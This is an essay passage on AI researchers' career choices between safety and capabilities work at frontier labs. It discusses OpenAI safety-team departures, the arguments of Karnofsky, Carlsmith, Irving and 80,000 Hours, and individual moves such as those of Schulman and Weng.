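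No lab publishes retention figures for its safety teams alone. The nearest substitute is an estimate that Kokotajlo gave in August 2024 for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at the company remained. The article names ten who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and John Schulman, so the estimate has some support beyond Kokotajlo's memory. OpenAI defended its safety record and approach in reply but did not give its own figure.

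If his figures are right, 53% of the group remained after several months, while SignalFire found that 67% of OpenAI's staff remained after two years. If 20% of staff left each year and each decided independently, a group of 30 would lose 14 or more people in about one year in 1,100, so ordinary turnover can't plausibly explain the departures.

But the count depends on whom Kokotajlo included. He was a critic of the company recalling a loosely defined group, and colleagues who left in protest are easier to remember than those who stayed. If the true group was 45 and the same 14 had left, the chance would be about one year in 19, which is unusual but not extraordinary. A count of departures based on who remained might also include people who were fired. OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, that April over alleged leaks.

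The departures weren't independent either. The breakup of the Superalignment team that May could have caused most of the 14 exits. But Kokotajlo told Goldman that the exits weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He suspected the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

He also described a chilling effect on publishing research about AGI risk, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Brundage made a similar complaint. Such limits would matter to people who took safety jobs partly to publish.

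Some of the 16 who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. If OpenAI published those moves, they would probably be better evidence about the choice than all the resignation letters.

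## Why do researchers who worry about AI risk sometimes choose capabilities work?

Some researchers who fear an AI catastrophe think capabilities work can help prevent one, and others like the work and do it despite their worries. A move from a safety team to pretraining therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher has stopped worrying about AI risk. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from essays, interviews and career advice. Many of the people making these arguments are well paid for the jobs they defend, so the reasons they give may not be why they took those jobs.

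### Keeping a careful lab at the frontier

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. He told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that there are ways to reduce AI risk "that you can only do if you're a competitive frontier AI company". Such a company can develop cheap safety measures for rivals to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and gather evidence of what advanced AI can do. A lab whose best model is two years out of date would struggle to do any of this. On this view, someone who makes pretraining cheaper at a careful lab helps reduce risk by protecting the lab's influence.

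Rival labs do seem to copy safety policies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within about a year.

The best reply is that a careful lab also speeds up the race, and may not give up its position when that would matter most. Even the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who decided to join Anthropic in 2025, is wary of counting on the company to act well when doing so would cripple its business. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he also mentions evidence that some early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier, though it now does push it. He thinks the company's early reluctance was genuine but gave way.

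Karnofsky has a large financial stake in the argument because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He also thinks outside groups can do as much good as a lab. Even if he's right about labs, a worried researcher needn't work on capabilities. If Anthropic can hire excellent pretraining researchers who aren't worried about AI risk, the worried ones could work on safety instead.

### Being in the room when the team trains the model

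Safety evaluators often see a model after its designers have made the main decisions. A pretraining researcher who worries about biological weapons can argue for leaving certain virology papers out of the training data while the team is choosing it, when the change is easy to make. An evaluator who finds the problem months later has to ask for retraining or rely on filters.

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone worried about AI should take a role that advances capabilities, and its *Anonymous advice* prints the 11 replies it received. One expert expected that people outside safety would have to absorb and implement the critical safety insights, so some of them should understand the risks. The expert also thought much of the benefit of safety researchers came from their influence on colleagues and institutions rather than from their research.

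A capabilities researcher's influence probably depends on rank. Another of the 11 would back taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, was also doubtful about this approach in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. He thought a few worried people inside a reckless company could do a lot of good, because they could take the easiest opportunities first. But he said most people who disagree with their company's mission last only a couple of years, and few can resist the culture around them. Some safety jobs, including those on OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team, now offer the same access as capabilities jobs.

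### Learning the skills first

One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous experts wished the labs would slow down, but still thought people early in their careers should probably take a technical job at a lab if it suited them better than the alternatives. The expert reasoned that junior researchers add little to capabilities and gain skills that are useful for safety later. Another expert said that criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer.

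Whether it is worth taking time to become more productive depends on how much time is left. Todd estimates that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost time in four or five years. Someone with six years in which their work matters would break even, since five years at 120% equals six at 100%. Someone with only three years would have to become 50% more productive in the first year to break even. Geoffrey Irving, who did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but said it could take 10 to 20.

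The calculation also assumes that the researcher later switches to safety. The expert who recommended these jobs warned about staying in a comfortable capabilities role, "continually getting promoted", and never reaching the core safety work. Safety and capabilities teams use much the same skills, so a researcher who can get a safety offer could usually learn them on the safety team.

### Somebody else would do it

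Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, told The New York Times when he left Google in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

One of the anonymous experts estimated that one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. The expert thought this effect would be much smaller than the benefit to safety of someone worried about AI risk gaining experience and influence.

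But researchers don't contribute equally. If the most productive 300 of those 6,000 produced half of all progress, one more like them would add 1/600 of it, ten times the average researcher's contribution. Frontier labs are trying to hire such people. 80,000 Hours also points out that getting an offer is a reason to think you'd do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries suggest labs are short of talent. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. 80,000 Hours adds that there's a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would happen anyway.

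Replaceability also weakens the case for taking a safety job. If the lab would otherwise hire someone nearly as good for an alignment role, a researcher who takes the role achieves less than they might hope.

### Safety progress that depends on capabilities

Some researchers expect better models to be easier to align, or at least easier to study. Irving says he disagreed with Dario Amodei about this when both were at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. In Irving's account, Amodei thought that if a lab trained a model on good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. If that is right, work on scaling contributes to alignment.

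Irving's counterexample comes from Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built around 2022. His team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions without racism but would readily write horribly racist poems. Irving accepts that generalisation improves as models do. But he expects a sharper change when AI surpasses the people supervising it, and there are no data yet from that situation.

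A more modest version of the argument is that researchers need capable models to test some safety methods, such as having AI models help people judge other models' answers. One of the anonymous experts replied with an example. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to experiment on and 10 years with it, and humanity has five years after such AI arrives before someone causes a disaster. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years. If capabilities work brings human-level AI forward from 10 years away to eight, they will have solved only 90% of the problem when time runs out.

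The reply is persuasive if some safety problems need years of sequential thought. It matters less if AI agents can soon do most of the research, as the labs are counting on.

### Why one more safety researcher might matter more

The invented lab in the compute section had 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, so one more person would add 0.1% to the first group or 1% to the second. Another of 80,000 Hours' experts argued that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because they speed up alignment research and, by not speeding up capabilities, leave more time for it. The impact is only doubled if the lab can't easily replace them on the capabilities side.

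Irving thinks safety researchers have mostly lost the advantage of being scarce at the labs. He argues that many of them should leave for governments or nonprofits, where one more person would do more good, though he added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. Irving joined the UK's AI Security Institute and later cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that is recruiting alignment researchers, so he benefits if people agree with him. But his argument fits what is known about compute, since each new member of a safety team with a fixed share of chips leaves less for the others.

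The most common objection to capabilities work is that it leaves less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours thinks a reasonable rule of thumb is to avoid jobs whose main effect is to speed progress towards transformative AI, but it allows exceptions, such as work at a lab so much more responsible than its rivals that its success makes everyone safer. Slowing research now could also make later progress more abrupt, because chips would keep accumulating in the meantime. Society would then have less time with models that are nearly, but not yet, dangerous.

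The guide describes scaling up pretraining as the work most likely to bring transformative AI closer, and post-training as less of a concern. It was last substantially updated in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning has since become a major source of progress, and Anthropic pays a large premium for people who do it. A researcher worried about AI risk who chose post-training today because it seemed less harmful than other capabilities work would be relying on outdated advice.

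### How the job changes the person

Another reason to avoid capabilities teams is that people come to think like their colleagues. One of the anonymous experts said that staff at capabilities labs tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another expert could imagine someone joining a lab to learn, making friends there, and becoming convinced that the risk is overblown without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

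Todd suggests keeping friends who will challenge you and writing down in advance which events would make you reconsider. He finds it suspiciously convenient when someone concludes that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing, high-paying company.

The evidence that researchers worry less about AI risk after joining capabilities teams is anecdotal, and some of it points the other way. Samuel Marks has said that concern about AI rises with seniority at Anthropic. People could also change their minds because their colleagues know more than they do. Still, if joining a team can change people's views, it is harder to interpret why pretraining researchers seem relaxed about AI risk. They may have chosen the team because they were relaxed, or become relaxed after joining.

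### Does safety work at a lab also speed up AI?

Researchers who choose safety might still end up advancing capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as an alignment technique and helped turn language models into products that attracted huge investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree about which research does. One anonymous expert also worried that even a pure gain in safety could be dangerous if it hid evidence of later problems or persuaded a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

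Todd accepts that safety research sometimes accelerates AI, but he is more afraid of fast progress with no safety research. His argument depends on how likely alignment is to work. Someone who thinks it can't work in time would expect safety research only to speed up AI, and should probably campaign for a pause instead.

Safety staff may also make a lab look more trustworthy than it is, which was part of Coxon's reason for refusing a safety job. A respected alignment team helps a company recruit, reassure regulators and answer critics, whether or not the company's leaders listen to the team. Researchers can reduce this effect by criticising their employer in public, if the company lets them.

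### Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's "constitution", the document that describes how the model should behave. This work is closer to alignment than capabilities, although it also shapes the product. His essay is useful because he sets out the case against his own choice in detail.

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic causes or contributes to that outcome. He also thinks nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He writes that a wiser world would not allow any company to try to build it.

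His first reason for going anyway was that he could improve Claude's instructions. Many alignment researchers expect the main danger to come from models that disobey their instructions, and he largely agrees. But a model that obeys badly written instructions could also be catastrophic, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He was already well suited to work on this problem, and he expected to learn a lot from seeing a frontier lab up close.

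He leans towards thinking that Anthropic does more good than harm. He feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without it, though he notes that this comparison should account for what its staff would otherwise be doing. He is less sure than he would like to be, and he doesn't treat the question as decisive, because one person's work can be good even at a harmful institution.

Carlsmith explains in a footnote when that exception applies. As a first approximation, he writes, an employee adds strength to whatever direction the institution is already pushing. An alignment researcher might push in a different direction. Carlsmith doesn't discuss capabilities jobs in these terms, but his reasoning applies to them too. A pretraining researcher mostly can't change the direction, so their case for joining depends much more on the lab being good for the world. Carlsmith's doubts about Anthropic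 would therefore weigh more against a pretraining job there than against his own.

Some of his other answers are weaker. He admits that safety-minded people are already too concentrated at Anthropic and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to the problem. To protect his independence, he negotiated the right to publish without company approval unless he's writing about his work there, and he would see losing that right as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit or see his shares fall. These precautions are sensible, but they only work if he notices when he needs them.

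A reader replied that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and complained that Carlsmith hadn't considered opposing the labs, for instance by working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss efforts to restrain AI development, which he supports, and argues that people inside labs can help with them. The bigger gap is that he chose not to publish his thinking on whether he could do more good elsewhere, which accounted for much of his uncertainty. The essay therefore gives a clearer account of why he considers the job acceptable than of why he preferred it to the alternatives.

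### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours recommends some safety, security and governance jobs at frontier labs. It advises against capabilities research, sales and most other roles unless people trust the lab's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. It also warns that, during hiring, some companies have encouraged applicants for risk-reduction roles to try other jobs, so people who wanted safety work may end up in other roles.

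One group of anonymous experts split fairly evenly on capabilities roles. About four were open to them under certain conditions, four were against them by default, and three thought the answer depended on the project or the person. One who was against them called the idea of speeding up "friendly" labs extremely irresponsible. Another expert thought people worried about AI focused too much on the harm of advancing capabilities, because one engineer's effect is usually small.

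Todd attributes much of this disagreement to different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless want an indefinite pause and see lab jobs as a distraction or worse. People who expect humanity to avoid catastrophe, and want to improve the odds, are much keener on lab jobs. He favours having some people work inside labs while others build support for a pause.

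The advisers have connections to the labs. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is the organisation Karnofsky cofounded, but it still discourages most lab jobs. Its newer page, *What should you do next?*, tells people already at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon" and urges them to use it. The page gives examples of staff who raised concerns internally and of some who left.

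### Interest, and doubt about the risk

Researchers may also choose capabilities work because they enjoy it. In a 2015 New Yorker article, Hinton, who was then at Google, said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Few researchers admit this, perhaps because it sounds worse than a strategic argument, so strategic arguments are probably overrepresented in researchers' public statements.

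Capabilities work also gives quick, clear feedback. A researcher can change a training method and see a better score by the next day, while someone studying how to control a superintelligence may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good. Quick feedback could appeal as much to researchers who worry about AI risk as to those who don't.

Others think the danger is exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, is a prominent sceptic. Todd recalls that Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers with this view have no reason to avoid a pretraining job on grounds of AI risk, and may feel they should take one if they expect AI to cure diseases or make people richer. There seems to be no survey of how many frontier-lab researchers think this way. Many probably accept that there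 is some risk but doubt that their own work affects it.

### Researchers who moved

John Schulman has moved in both directions between capabilities and safety work. He led the post-training of the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. He later took on part of the Superalignment team's agenda, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted to return to hands-on technical work as well as concentrate on alignment. His job at OpenAI already covered alignment, so he may have left as much for the hands-on work as for the focus on alignment.

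About six months later he left Anthropic for a startup run by his former OpenAI colleague Mira Murati. Fortune said it was unclear why he had left so soon. The startup became Thinking Machines Lab, and he was its chief scientist by September 2026, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. His 2024 move alone would make him look like a researcher who gave up a senior position for alignment. He may have left Anthropic because he changed his mind about alignment, disliked something there, or wanted to build a company with former colleagues. He may still work on alignment, since a chief scientist can choose many of his own problems.

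Lilian Weng has moved from safety towards capabilities. She ran OpenAI's safety systems research, left in late 2024 and cofounded Thinking Machines with Murati. She stepped down in July 2026, saying that the strain of being a cofounder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that OpenAI confirmed within days that she was returning to the company to work on recursive self-improvement.

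She left the startup because of her health, but that doesn't explain why she chose that project over one of the safety jobs OpenAI was advertising. She may think that the people building self-improving AI should include someone who has run a safety team, or she may have found self-improving AI the most interesting problem available.
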